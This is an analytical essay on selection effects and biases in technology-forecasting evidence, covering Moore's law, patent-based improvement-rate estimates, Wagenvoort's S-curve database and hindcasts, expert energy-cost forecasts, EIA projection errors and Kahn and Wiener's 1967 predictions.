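Someone who uses the full record of Moore's law to judge how fast technologies improve will expect too much. The bias runs the other way if they compare its later years with its earlier ones, which will exaggerate the decline.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, are among the economists whom the objection targets. But they don't argue that chips are improving more slowly. In their framework,

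growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If the doubling time is unchanged, each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much, a decline of 6% or 7% a year over about 45 years.

Regression to the mean in the growth rate can't produce this result, because the calculation holds the growth rate constant. Selection could still affect the number of researchers. Suppose every technology gets harder to improve, but only some attract enough money for their makers to keep hiring. Those technologies keep improving exponentially for decades and become famous. Moore's law would then show an unusually large increase in researchers because chipmakers could afford to keep hiring them.

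Bloom and colleagues can reply that Moore's law is only one of their cases, and that they found the same pattern across various industries, products and firms. Some of these cases are open to the same objection. Crop yields, for instance, are an obvious choice partly because they rose so much in the past, though people had cared about harvests for thousands of years before that. The objection is weaker against the estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which sceptics also cite in the AI debate. That estimate is for the United States economy as a whole, which nobody picked because it had been improving faster than other candidates. The objection therefore weakens Moore's law as an example more than it weakens the paper's conclusion.

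### Estimating improvement rates from patents

To find out how unusual Moore's law is, we would ideally measure the improvement rates of many technologies that nobody had picked for improving quickly. Few technologies have long performance records, but nearly all have patents. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patents to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 technologies.

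Singh and colleagues began with about 5.1 million American patents granted between 1976 and June 2015. Each belongs to at least one class in the American classification system and one in the international system. They treated every pair of classes, one from each system, as a possible technology. They discarded pairs that shared fewer patents than chance would produce. Image projectors and electrical switchboards, for example, had two patents in common, when about nine would be expected if the classes were unrelated. They also dropped pairs with fewer than 100 patents. The remaining 1,757 pairs contain 97% of the patents.

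Next they measured how central each patent is. Patents cite earlier patents, forming chains of citations from old inventions to new ones. A patent is central if many of these chains pass through it. Because citation habits vary between fields and periods, the researchers compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 shuffled versions of the network. The shuffling changed who cited whom but kept the number and age of each patent's citations. They then ranked the patents granted in each year on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the ranks within each technology.

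The last step turns this average, X, into a yearly rate:

estimated rate = C × e^(bX)

The constants C and b come from 30 technologies whose performance other researchers had measured directly. Triulzi and Magee's figures for these technologies imply that b is about 6.2, so raising the average centrality by 0.1 nearly doubles the estimated rate. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) found that centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in improvement rates among the 30 technologies. Singh and colleagues suggest that central technologies improve faster because they benefit more from advances elsewhere.

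| Technology | Estimated rate per year |
|---|---|
| Network management for client-server software | 228.8% |
| Data management, especially for online commerce | 178.1% |
| Routing in computer networks | 113.9% |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% |
| Image analysis and digital watermarking | 42.1% |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% |
| Candles | 2.8% |
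| Mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment | 1.9% |

These rates are logarithmic, like the drifts, but positive because they measure performance. Logarithmic rates are close to ordinary percentage increases for technologies that improve slowly, but much lower for those that improve fast. A rate of 228.8% means roughly tenfold growth per year, whereas an ordinary increase of 228.8% would be a little more than threefold.

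The average rate is 19% a year, but a few very fast technologies pull it up. More than 60% of the technologies improve at less than 12.5% a year, and 83% at less than 25%. Only 201, or 11%, improve faster than the 36.5% that Singh and colleagues use for Moore's law. In Farmer and Lafond's collection, five of the 66 series, or 8%, improve at about that rate or faster. The two collections came about in very different ways, so their agreement is good evidence that Moore's law is far from typical.

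The improvement rate of chips is much less exceptional within computing. Of the 174 technologies in computers and communications, 106 (61%) have a higher estimated rate than chips, compared with only about 6% of other technologies.

AI's position among these technologies is harder to determine. Singh and colleagues described only the 50 largest, 20 fastest and 20 slowest technologies, and labelled none of these as AI. Image analysis, at 42%, is probably the closest. One technology with a rate of 182% belongs to the international patent class that includes neural networks, but Singh and colleagues describe its patents as methods for presenting information on the web. The data also stop in June 2015, almost four years before GPT-2, the earliest model in METR's trend.

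### What the 30 measured technologies carry over

Using patents removes some of the selection. Inventors apply for a patent before they know whether a product will sell, so the records include many inventions that failed. They also cover products such as hammocks and clothes hangers, whose progress hardly anyone would measure. However, requiring 100 patents excludes fields that never attracted much effort and some that were just starting in 2015.

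Converting centrality to improvement rates reintroduces another selection effect. Researchers chose the 30 measured technologies because credible sources had long series on them, much as Nagy and colleagues chose theirs. This would not bias the estimates if, among equally central technologies, the fast and the slow were equally likely to have such a series. But people may well keep better records of things that improve. Suppose that half the technologies at some level of centrality improve at 5% a year and half at 15%, and that the faster ones are three times as likely to have a record. The true average is 10%, but the average among those with a record is 12.5%. The formula would then give 12.5% for every technology at that level, including those without a record.

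The formula also can't produce a rate of zero or below, because e^(bX) is always positive. The 30 measured rates couldn't have been negative either, because the researchers fitted them only to record-breaking values, which can't get worse over time. The estimates therefore can't show how many technologies have stopped improving or become more expensive, as nuclear power did. Singh and colleagues note that their distribution looks like the one for Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies and take this as support for their method. But part of the resemblance arises because Farmer and Lafond had removed the technologies that weren't clearly improving.

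The highest estimates are the least secure. None of the 30 technologies with measured rates is software, and the fastest rate among them is 65%, for optical telecommunications. Electronic computation has the highest average centrality of the 30, at 0.76, and its measured rate is 33%, but the formula predicts 102% from its patents. The formula is therefore already three times too high for electronic computation, and an estimate of 229% extrapolates it well beyond the data, to a centrality of about 0.9. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports later estimates, in which the top rate is 216% and belongs to a different kind of software. The broad pattern hardly changed, with more than 80% of technologies still below 25%.

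Individual estimates are rough even within the range of the data. For nine of the 30 technologies, the estimate differs from the measured rate by more than a factor of two. The estimates also vary less than the true rates because they reflect only the variation that centrality explains. If centrality explains 64% of the variance in the logarithm of the rates, the true logarithms are spread about 1.25 times as widely as the estimated ones. Some technologies with patents of ordinary centrality must therefore be improving much faster or more slowly than the method indicates.

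The researchers tested whether their choice of technologies mattered by repeatedly fitting the formula to a random half of the 30 and using it to predict the other half. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, likewise reported that an earlier patent measure was very robust to the selection of technologies. But like Farmer and Lafond's random halves, such tests can't detect a bias that all the measured technologies share. A better test would be to take a random sample of the 1,757 technologies, find or reconstruct performance data for each, and compare the results with the estimates.

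Such a sample would also need recent data, because some of the 30 series end early. The passenger aircraft series runs from 1926 to 1975 and gives a rate of 12% a year. The patents that are supposed to predict this rate date from 1976 onwards, by which time the airspeed record had stopped rising. The test would also have to count the years without a new record. The researchers fitted each rate only to new records, so a stall that continues to the end of a series adds no data points and doesn't lower the rate.

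## A database of 120 technologies that completed their growth

Cost and performance series mostly follow technologies that are still improving, so they offer little evidence about how growth ends. For his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) assembled a database of 120 technologies whose growth had levelled off, from twelfth-century monasteries to mobile phones. Farmer and Lafond were among his supervisors. Most of the series measure *diffusion*, the spread of a technology, by how much of it is in use.

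Before using the data, Wagenvoort asks why forecasts based on S-curves have so often been too low. Part of his answer is statistical and would hold even if nobody had chosen the technologies based on how they turned out.

### Why early fits put the ceiling too low

To fit a simple S-curve, a forecaster has to estimate its early growth rate, its ceiling and the date when it reaches half that ceiling. Early data give a fairly good estimate of the growth rate, but the forecaster has to infer the ceiling from a slight bend in the curve, which measurement errors can easily hide or exaggerate.

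Suppose a technology is heading for a ceiling of 1,000, and we measure it three times at equal intervals while it is still at or below 10% of that. The true values are 6.90, 27.03 and 100. Exactly one logistic curve passes through three such points, and its ceiling L is given by

1/L = (z₁z₃ − z₂²)/(z₁ + z₃ − 2z₂)

where each z is 1 divided by the measurement. Now let every measurement be 5% too high or 5% too low. There are eight equally likely combinations.

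| First | Middle | Last | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Low | 254 |
| High | High | Low | 369 |
| Low | High | High | 433 |
| Low | Low | Low | 950 |
| High | High | High | 1,050 |
| High | Low | High | None |
| High | Low | Low | None |
| Low | Low | High | None |

Growth seems to be speeding up in the last three rows, so no S-curve fits. An analyst trying to fit one would probably discard these results. The five remaining ceilings have a median of 433, less than half the true figure. Discarding the results without a ceiling is itself a selection effect, and it makes forecasts too low.

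Wagenvoort found a downward bias even when he kept such fits. He simulated 10,000 technologies at each stage of growth, with 50 yearly measurements and typical errors of about 10%, and allowed fitted ceilings up to 100 times the true one. The table shows the results when the data stop at 5% of the ceiling.

| Fitting method | Median fitted ceiling, as a multiple of the true one | Middle half of the fits |
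|---|---|---|
| Method matched to the type of error | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.55 |
| Ordinary non-linear least squares | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 |

Non-linear least squares, which Ge and colleagues used to fit their single S-curve of AI progress, minimises the squared error in the level itself. A few of its fits give forecasts so high that the average forecast is far above the true value, even though the typical forecast is too low.

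The bias persisted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve. At 5%, the halfway point was ten years away, but the typical matched fit put it only seven years away. Forecasts from these fits stayed close to the truth until the technology reached about 20% of its ceiling, then fell below it. Growing from 5% to 20% takes about five years at the simulated rate, so a forecaster could build up a good record before going badly wrong.

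Wagenvoort attributes the problem to the many combinations of ceiling and halfway date that fit early data almost equally well. This explains why the ceiling is so uncertain, but not why estimates of it are typically too low, a pattern he shows by simulation.

The direction of the bias also depends on the measurement errors. When errors were proportional to the level and about 10% in size, a suitable fitting method was almost unbiased from the start. With very large errors and only 20 measurements, the typical estimated ceiling was too high at every stage. S-curve fits therefore often underestimate the ceiling under conditions that forecasters could plausibly face, but they don't do so under all conditions.

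This bias can cause repeated underprediction in any set of technologies, including a random sample. But it applies only to forecasts made by fitting an S-curve. The International Energy Agency's scenarios rest on assumptions about policy and the economy, so their underprediction of solar power may have other causes.

### Correcting the ceiling

The correction assumes that the fitted growth rate and error size are roughly right even when the fitted ceiling is wrong. Wagenvoort fits the real data, then uses the fitted growth rate and error size to simulate many technologies with a known ceiling. He finds the stage of growth at which fits to the simulated data put the halfway point as far from the last measurement as the real fit does. If the fitted ceilings at that stage average 40% of the true ceiling, he divides the real estimate by 0.4, so a fitted ceiling of 400 becomes 1,000.

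In simulations where the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the correction brought the median estimate close to the true ceiling. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.6 to 1.25 times the true ceiling. The correction helped less when the errors were twice as large. For data that stopped between 1% and 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate was still only 30% to 80% of the true ceiling.

Wagenvoort applied the method to solar panels and electric cars. The corrected fit projects 9,035 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030, up from 1,852 in 2024. The International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario has 6,699 gigawatts in 2030. The fit also projects that electric cars will make up about 70% of new car sales in 2030, compared with 65% in the agency's scenario.

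These are illustrations more than forecasts. The solar data have errors about five times as large as those in the main simulations, and Wagenvoort says the method is unsuited to errors that large. The electric-car series has smaller errors but only 15 yearly observations.

### From 1,362 series to 120

To test forecasts of a ceiling, a researcher needs technologies that have reached one. Wagenvoort gathered 1,362 series from academic papers, public databases, government reports and industry publications. Many covered the same technology in different countries, so they represented only 339 technologies.

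| Step | Series left | Technologies left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw collection | 1,362 | 339 |
| Cut off any decline after the peak | 1,362 | 339 |
| Require at least ten data points | 958 | 290 |
| Require a maximum above 80% of the estimated ceiling | 668 | 216 |
| Require at least five points below 35% of the ceiling | 457 | 155 |
| Keep one series per technology | 155 | 155 |
| Remove unfinished, erratic or unsuitable series | 121 | 121 |
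| Remove nine outlying data points | 121 | 121 |
| Remove one of two nearly identical vaccine series | 120 | 120 |

The selection steps keep only 9% of the series but 35% of the technologies. Requiring a nearly finished curve removes 74 technologies, more than any other step, and requiring early data removes another 61.

Wagenvoort cuts off the years of decline, so a technology that later disappeared can still count as having completed its growth. The database includes telegraphs and steamships. A statistical test found a decline in 306 series, and he overrode the test's cut-off date in 85 of them after looking at the graphs.

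The 80% test relies on a ceiling estimated from a fitted curve, so a technology that is still growing can pass if the estimate is too low. Lithium-ion batteries, satellite launches and high-speed rail all passed, but Wagenvoort later removed them because their graphs showed no sign of levelling off. They were among the 34 entries he dropped at that step. Others had sudden jumps or persistent fluctuations, and one, British GDP, was not a technology.

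Wagenvoort cut some series in ways that changed the history they show. Japanese cane sugar consumption collapsed during the Second World War and recovered afterwards. He removed the pre-war data and the later decline, leaving a rise from 1945 to 2002 that looks like the spread of a new product. He also deleted three wartime years from the series on American bauxite, the ore of aluminium. These cuts help to isolate ordinary growth, but they also make the past look less disrupted than it was.

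### One growth formula

The formula that Wagenvoort chose is the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, which biologists first used for the growth of animals:

growth rate = k × (1 − (Y/L)^β)

Y is the current level, L is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate when Y is far below L. The shape parameter β determines how early growth slows. Setting β to 1 gives the logistic curve, but Wagenvoort sets β to two thirds for every technology.

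| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, logistic curve | Growth rate with β = ⅔ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% of k | 95% of k |
| 5% | 95% of k | 86% of k |
| 10% | 90% of k | 78% of k |
| 25% | 75% of k | 60% of k |
| 50% | 50% of k | 37% of k |

With β at two thirds, growth slows earlier, and the final approach to the ceiling takes longer. The largest yearly additions come at about 46% of the ceiling instead of 50%.

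Wagenvoort rescaled the 120 technologies, which include canals and kidney transplants, to the same ceiling, growth rate and timing. The formula then explained 93% of the variation in their paths. That is a close fit for such a varied group, but each technology had its own fitted ceiling, growth rate and date, and the filters had already removed series that did not resemble a finished S-curve. The logistic curve also fitted most of the technologies well, so the data don't clearly single out one formula.

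The technologies may not all share the same β. Separate estimates for each technology varied widely, but estimates for simulated technologies that all had a β of two thirds showed a similar spread, so the variation could come from short, noisy records. Using one value also avoids fitting another parameter to as few as ten data points.

The preferred formula can change with the data and methods. In a seminar abstract, Farmer describes 47 technologies, also ranging from monasteries to mobile phones, and recommends the Gompertz curve, in which the growth rate falls from the start. Wagenvoort rejects that curve for forecasting. He shows that averaging technologies with different growth rates and dates can produce what looks like a Gompertz curve even when none of the technologies follows one.

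The definition of diffusion also matters. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito studied about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve once the data include how intensively people use them. For example, the share of households with a telephone can level off while the number of calls keeps rising. About a third of the series in Wagenvoort's database are shares, which cannot exceed 100%, and the rest are absolute quantities such as tonnes or kilometres.

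Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that S-curves are useful empirical regularities but not causal mechanisms or universal laws. This is a sensible way to read the 120 technologies, because their common shape is good evidence of how completed growth tends to look but doesn't explain why a particular technology stopped growing at the level it did.

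Wagenvoort also used the database to test whether early growth is exponential. He examined growth up to 10% of the ceiling in 131 series, including 11 extra energy series. He found no significant change in the growth rate in 116 of them. The rate fell in 14 of the other 15, mostly because growth had been unusually fast at the very start. Some series had only five or six observations in this range, though, so the test could easily have missed a gradual slowdown.

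### Hindcasts from early data

Wagenvoort made hindcasts from the dates when technologies had reached 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of their ceilings. For each hindcast, he started with plausible ranges for the ceiling, growth rate and error size, then narrowed them using the technology's data up to that date.

He describes the forecasts as typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead, with a technology at only 5% of its ceiling. His detailed results are somewhat less favourable. The table expresses his typical errors, averaged over later stages of growth, as factors, where a factor of 2 means the forecast was double or half the true level.

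| Share of the ceiling at the time of the forecast | β = ⅔ | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

When a technology has reached 5% of its final level, the preferred formula's forecasts are typically off by a factor of 2.5, or 2.4 for the final level. The technology will still grow 20-fold, so an error of 2.4 means forecasting roughly 8-fold or 48-fold growth instead. Such a forecast is still useful because it rules out both an imminent halt and hundredfold growth.

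The Gompertz curve has the smallest errors from 10% onwards. Wagenvoort still prefers his formula because the Gompertz forecasts tend to be too low and their stated ranges too narrow, especially early on.

Only 68 of the 120 technologies have enough data for a forecast from 5%. The other 52 have fewer than five observations that early. The most striking result therefore comes from technologies that somebody began measuring when they were still rare, and these may not be typical even of the database.

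A forecaster at the time would also not have known that a technology was at 5% of its final level. Suppose two products each have a million users, and one will grow to 20 million and the other to 2 million. The hindcasts put the first in the 5% row and the second in the 50% row, but someone forecasting both wouldn't know which row applied to each. The forecasting method doesn't use this percentage, but anyone who picks an error from the table does.

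Technologies outgrew the original forecast ranges too often, so Wagenvoort widened the ranges to match the hindcasts. When he left out each technology in turn and recalculated the adjustment, it hardly changed, so no single technology accounts for it. But like Farmer and Lafond's use of random halves, this check cannot detect a bias that all the technologies share. If successful technologies are more likely to enter a database, the upper end of the ranges could look too low even if it is high enough for technologies in general.

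### Solar and wind power in 2050

Wagenvoort then forecast how much energy solar panels and wind turbines will supply worldwide. Neither technology is among the 120. A petawatt-hour (PWh) is a trillion kilowatt-hours, and the world generated about 31 PWh of electricity in 2024.

| | Output in 2024 | Median forecast for 2050 | 90% range for 2050 | Estimated share of ceiling already reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
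| Solar | 1.9 PWh | About 80 PWh | 13 to 470 PWh | 0.3% to 14% |
| Wind | Just over 2 PWh | About 5 PWh | 4 to 17 PWh | 12% to 63% |

Wind and solar start from almost the same output, but wind's growth has begun to slow, while solar's is still nearly exponential. The model can therefore estimate wind's ceiling much better. For solar, the top of the range of estimated ceilings is 36 times the bottom.

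The median solar forecast is about ten times the typical figure in the 1,837 scenarios the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collected for its latest assessment. It roughly equals all the useful energy the world consumes today. The top of the range is nearly six times that amount. The model uses only solar's past growth, so it does not account for how much energy people will want, what it will cost or what else they could use.

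*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published by INET Oxford in August, revised the solar range to 18–290 PWh, with a median of about 85. The median hardly moved, but the top of the range fell by 38%. The upper limit is therefore much less certain than the central forecast. Even the lower limit is more than nine times solar's output in 2024.

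### Which technologies are missing

Wagenvoort chose only technologies that have levelled off, so he knows the outcome of every forecast. He cannot use them to estimate how often growth levels off, because his selection guarantees a rate of 100%. He acknowledges that his model assumes S-curve growth and that his results apply only to technologies that follow such a curve.

The minimum length excludes products that their makers soon withdraw, as it does in the Performance Curve Database, and Wagenvoort concedes that his sources focus on successful technologies. But the database can still include a technology that few people adopt, if someone kept records. For example, a product that spreads to 2% of households over 20 years and stays there has completed its growth.

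The database is therefore more likely to omit abrupt failures than modest successes. Suppose that 100 technologies look alike after five years, and that within the next two years 40 of them collapse, 30 level off at a low ceiling and 30 level off at a high one. If the survivors were well documented, the database would contain only those 60. It would correctly show that success varies in scale, but it would not show the 40% chance of collapse.

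The database also leaves out technologies that are still growing. These may turn out to have much higher ceilings than the finished ones, so omitting them could make forecasts too low. Omitting failures pushes forecasts up. Nobody knows the size of either bias, so we can't assume they cancel out.

Wagenvoort also acknowledges that he relied on personal judgment in filtering the data and had no strict definition of a technology. When he combined national figures into a world total, he counted countries with missing data as zero, which can make early adoption look lower than it was. To check his filtering, he repeated the hindcasts with a less filtered set of 154 technologies and found similar results. This is good evidence that his later, more subjective removals did not produce the findings. But the 154 technologies had already passed the tests for length, early data and an apparent ceiling,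 so the larger set still leaves out technologies that failed early.

### Nuclear power as a disrupted case

Nuclear power is one of the 120. Farmer and Lafond excluded it from their hindcasts because its cost rose, but a technology can spread while becoming more expensive. Wagenvoort measures nuclear electricity as a share of the world's useful energy from 1965 to 2002.

He treats nuclear energy as an example of exogenous disruption, in which something outside the normal process of growth changes a technology's path. He also tests his forecasting method on energy cases that he chose for their difficulty, including supply shocks and abrupt regulatory slowdowns. The model cannot predict such events, since its only input is past growth. It also cannot forecast the effects of a particular policy change.

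In the data, a disrupted technology can look exactly like one that has saturated its market. If regulators stop new construction when a technology has reached a tenth of its potential market, its growth levels off and the fitted ceiling is close to the level it has already reached. To judge whether growth could resume, a forecaster needs to know whether customers, costs or regulators stopped it, which the curve doesn't show.

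Keeping nuclear power in the database is the right choice for measuring forecast errors, because a forecaster can't tell beforehand which technologies will be disrupted, as nuclear power was. Measuring only undisturbed technologies would understate the errors in real forecasts. Wagenvoort's removal of wartime data also understates them slightly, though it involves few of the series.

### Why newer technologies look faster

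Wagenvoort finds that initial growth rates among the 120 technologies tend to rise roughly exponentially with the year of the first observation. He warns that this may partly be a selection effect, because new technologies that grow slowly have not had time to complete their growth and so are not in the database.

This effect can be strong. Under his formula, when β is two thirds, a technology takes about 7.3/k years to grow from 1% to 80% of its ceiling.

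| Initial growth rate k | Years from 1% to 80% | At 1% in 1900: finished by 2024? | At 1% in 1990: finished by 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 91 | Yes | No |
| 0.16 | 45 | Yes | No |
| 0.24 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.32 | 23 | Yes | Yes |

Suppose these four growth rates were equally common in both years. A database compiled in 2024 would include all four of the older technologies, with an average rate of 0.20, but only the two fastest newer ones, with an average of 0.28. Growth would seem to have become 40% faster even though the mix of growth rates was the same in both years.

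Technology may really be spreading faster than it used to, and Wagenvoort cites earlier studies that found this. But a fair comparison would have to include the slow technologies of the 1990s that are still growing, or drop older technologies that took more than 34 years to finish growing.

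## Collections of published forecasts and how they scored

To check the claim that experts keep underestimating technology, researchers need forecasts that people published and a record of what happened next. Hindcasts are not enough because they test formulas rather than people's forecasts. Researchers have scored several collections of published forecasts.

The usual label for the error, "too low", is ambiguous. A forecast too low for solar capacity is pessimistic about solar power, while one too low for its cost is optimistic. A clearer label is *too cautious* if the technology arrived sooner, spread further or got cheaper than expected, and *too hopeful* if it fell short.

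### Expert estimates of energy costs

Analysts often forecast a technology's cost using an *expert elicitation*, a structured survey in which specialists give a range of likely costs as well as a best guess. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such surveys with four formulas based on Wright's law or Moore's law in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They applied each formula to data up to some past year, then checked both kinds of forecast against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

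Only six technologies had both a survey and a cost record: nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser (devices that use electricity to make hydrogen from water). According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from the European Commission's research service, the median forecasts from both experts and formulas were higher than the actual cost for five of the six. The exception was probably nuclear power, which has the clearest history of rising costs.

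The experts did worse than the formulas. The actual cost fell within the formulas' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges much more often than within the experts'. The formulas' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns that six technologies are too few to show that formulas usually beat experts.

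The formulas simply extend past trends, yet they erred in the same direction as the experts, so expert caution can't be the whole explanation. Costs must have fallen faster in the years before 2019 than the earlier data implied. A similar formula showed no clear bias in either direction in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of 53 technologies, at horizons of up to 11 years. The costs of these energy technologies therefore seem to have fallen unusually fast that decade, which Meng and colleagues attribute to widespread policies and to social and market forces.

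Five out of six is also weaker evidence than it looks. If forecasts were equally likely to err in either direction and the technologies were independent, forecasts for at least five of the six would be too cautious 11% of the time. But the six include two kinds of wind power and two kinds of electrolyser. If each pair always erred in the same direction and nuclear power was the exception, the forecasts were too cautious for three of four families of technology. Chance would produce at least three out of four 31% of the time.

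Batteries are a more extreme case. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which pointed to a battery price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Battery packs reached that price in 2024. The paper uses this miss to argue for replacing expert forecasts with experience curves. Because the example was chosen to support that argument, it doesn't show how often experts miss by that much.

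Wind power costs fell far more in five years than experts surveyed in 2015 had predicted. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports a 2020 survey in which experts expected costs in 2050 to be half of what the 2015 survey had implied. Some people now recommend this kind of revision to AI forecasters.

Costs rose soon afterwards. The Clean Air Task Force (2023), an environmental group, reported moderate cost increases in solar and onshore wind projects. It also blamed rigid reliance on specific forecasts for the cancellation of offshore wind projects in Britain and the United States. Meng and colleagues scored forecasts against costs in 2019, before this increase, and a later end date might have made the forecasters look less cautious. A few years of rising costs can't refute a forecast for 2050, though, and costs may well start falling again.

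### Nuclear power and the opposite error

For decades, forecasters expected American nuclear power to cost about a third of what it actually did. Like the solar forecasters, they guessed too low, but because they were forecasting costs, they were clearly too optimistic.

An error that stays near a factor of three for decades needs an explanation, since forecasters could see the actual costs as they went along. At the drift of +0.13 a year in Farmer and Lafond's nuclear series, the cost triples in

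ln 3 / 0.13 ≈ 8.5 years

A forecaster who looked eight or nine years ahead and assumed that the cost would stop rising would have made a forecast that was too low by a factor of three. Another who did the same ten years later, starting from the higher cost, would have been wrong by the same factor. The calculation shows that this assumption alone could produce the error, though it doesn't prove that nuclear forecasters reasoned this way.

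The same habit would make solar forecasters too cautious, and they did keep expecting growth to level off. If nuclear forecasters expected a cost increase to level off, both groups gave too little weight to the existing trend. The mistake would look like pessimism about solar and optimism about nuclear because solar was improving while nuclear was getting more expensive. The lesson would then be to give trends more weight rather than to be more optimistic about technology.

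*Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025) also reports errors in both directions. Forecasters underestimated how fast renewable energy would improve and spread, but overestimated nuclear energy and bioenergy with carbon capture (burning plant matter and storing the carbon dioxide underground).

Experts may exaggerate the prospects of the technology they work on in order to promote it. They may also underestimate those prospects, which Trancik and colleagues call the pessimism hypothesis. Specialists know every obstacle in detail, and people may be bad at imagining the combined effect of many small improvements. The researchers call for more data on past investments and their results to test this hypothesis. Until someone tests it, any forecasting error can be explained after the fact by one bias or the other. Self-promotion would explain why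 forecasts for nuclear power were too high, and pessimism why those for solar were too low.

### Where solar and shale sit among the EIA's projections

The solar projections in Alexander's list came from the International Energy Agency. A different agency, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), publishes projections for American energy and regularly reviews how they turned out. Its reviews cover its main measures whether or not the errors became famous, so readers can see how unusual the famous errors are.

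EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares projections published since 1994 with outcomes up to 2021. It makes 31 comparisons of 27 measures, because it gives four prices both with and without adjustment for inflation. The table shows 11 of the comparisons.

| Measure | Average error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Net petroleum imports | 488% | 74% |
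| Electricity from coal | 49% | 98% |
| Electricity from solar | 46% | 20% |
| Price of imported crude oil, adjusted for inflation | 46% | 33% |
| Electricity from wind | 29% | 16% |
| Electricity from natural gas | 20% | 8% |
| Crude oil production | 19% | 32% |
| Energy used per dollar of GDP | 12% | 96% |
| Natural gas production | 11% | 39% |
| Total energy consumption | 9% | 81% |
| Electricity from nuclear power | 4% | 63% |

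Solar has the sixth-largest percentage error of the 31. Two other famous misses, crude oil production and natural gas production, came from the shale boom, when new drilling methods released oil and gas from dense rock. They rank only 15th and 19th. Their averages include projections for years before the boom, so the later errors were larger than the averages.

Net imports come first partly because they are the difference between imports and exports, which can be close to zero even when both are large. Suppose a country imports 10 units and exports 9. A forecaster who predicted imports correctly but expected exports of 6 would be off by a third on exports and by 300% on net imports, forecasting 4 instead of 1.

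Solar's percentage error is high for a similar reason, since solar was a small source for most of the period. The average solar error was 38 billion kilowatt-hours, compared with 281 billion for natural gas and 513 billion for coal. Someone who ranked the EIA's errors by absolute size would hardly notice solar, which stands out because its percentage error is large and about four in five of the projections were too low.

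The EIA was usually too cautious on the measures closest to technical progress, including solar, wind, drilling and efficiency. In 20 of the 31 comparisons, its projections were too high more often than too low, but mostly because it overestimated how much energy Americans would use and how much coal they would burn. It also overestimated the energy used per dollar of GDP 96% of the time, which means the economy became more efficient than projected.

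These errors are linked, so they aren't separate instances of caution. Electricity from all sources has to add up to projected demand, so a projection with too much coal tends to have too little of something else. The choice of years also matters. The solar and wind comparisons start with the 2007 edition because the EIA wanted to focus on the years when solar and wind were gaining share. For coal prices, the period affects the direction of the error. In the 2022 review, inflation-adjusted projections of coal prices were too low 58% of the time. But EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), which uses editions since 2005, finds that actual prices were generally lower than projected.

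The Reference case, the main projection in each edition, assumes that current laws stay in force and that tax credits expire on schedule, so it is not quite a forecast either. Congress extended the credits for wind and solar several times, and each extension made the earlier projections too low. EIA analysts had to leave out further extensions even if they felt sure Congress would pass them. Repeated errors of this kind are weak evidence about forecasters who are free to use their own judgment and change their minds, as Cotra did.

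That rule can't explain the shale errors, which show that a forecaster with no history of bias can become badly biased when the technology changes. According to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, which predates the boom, projections of crude oil production had been off by only about 5% on average, with about half too high and half too low. According to the 2026 review, gas production later exceeded, in some years, even a scenario that assumed larger resources and faster technical progress.

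### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Much of the interest in energy forecasts came from those that were wrong about solar power. In collections that cover more fields, technology compares less favorably with what was forecast. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century.

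Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight experts to score the list of forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the method. Each expert rated each innovation on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 a prediction that might still come true, and 5 an absurd prediction. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were accurate.

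The best-rated forecasts included direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Albright scored the whole list, so he couldn't favour hits or misses. He kept the vague forecasts and let each judge interpret them. The judges disagreed most about ambiguous entries, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Averaging can hide this disagreement. If four judges rated an innovation as a remarkable success and the other four said it hadn't happened yet, the average would be 2 and the forecast would count as accurate.

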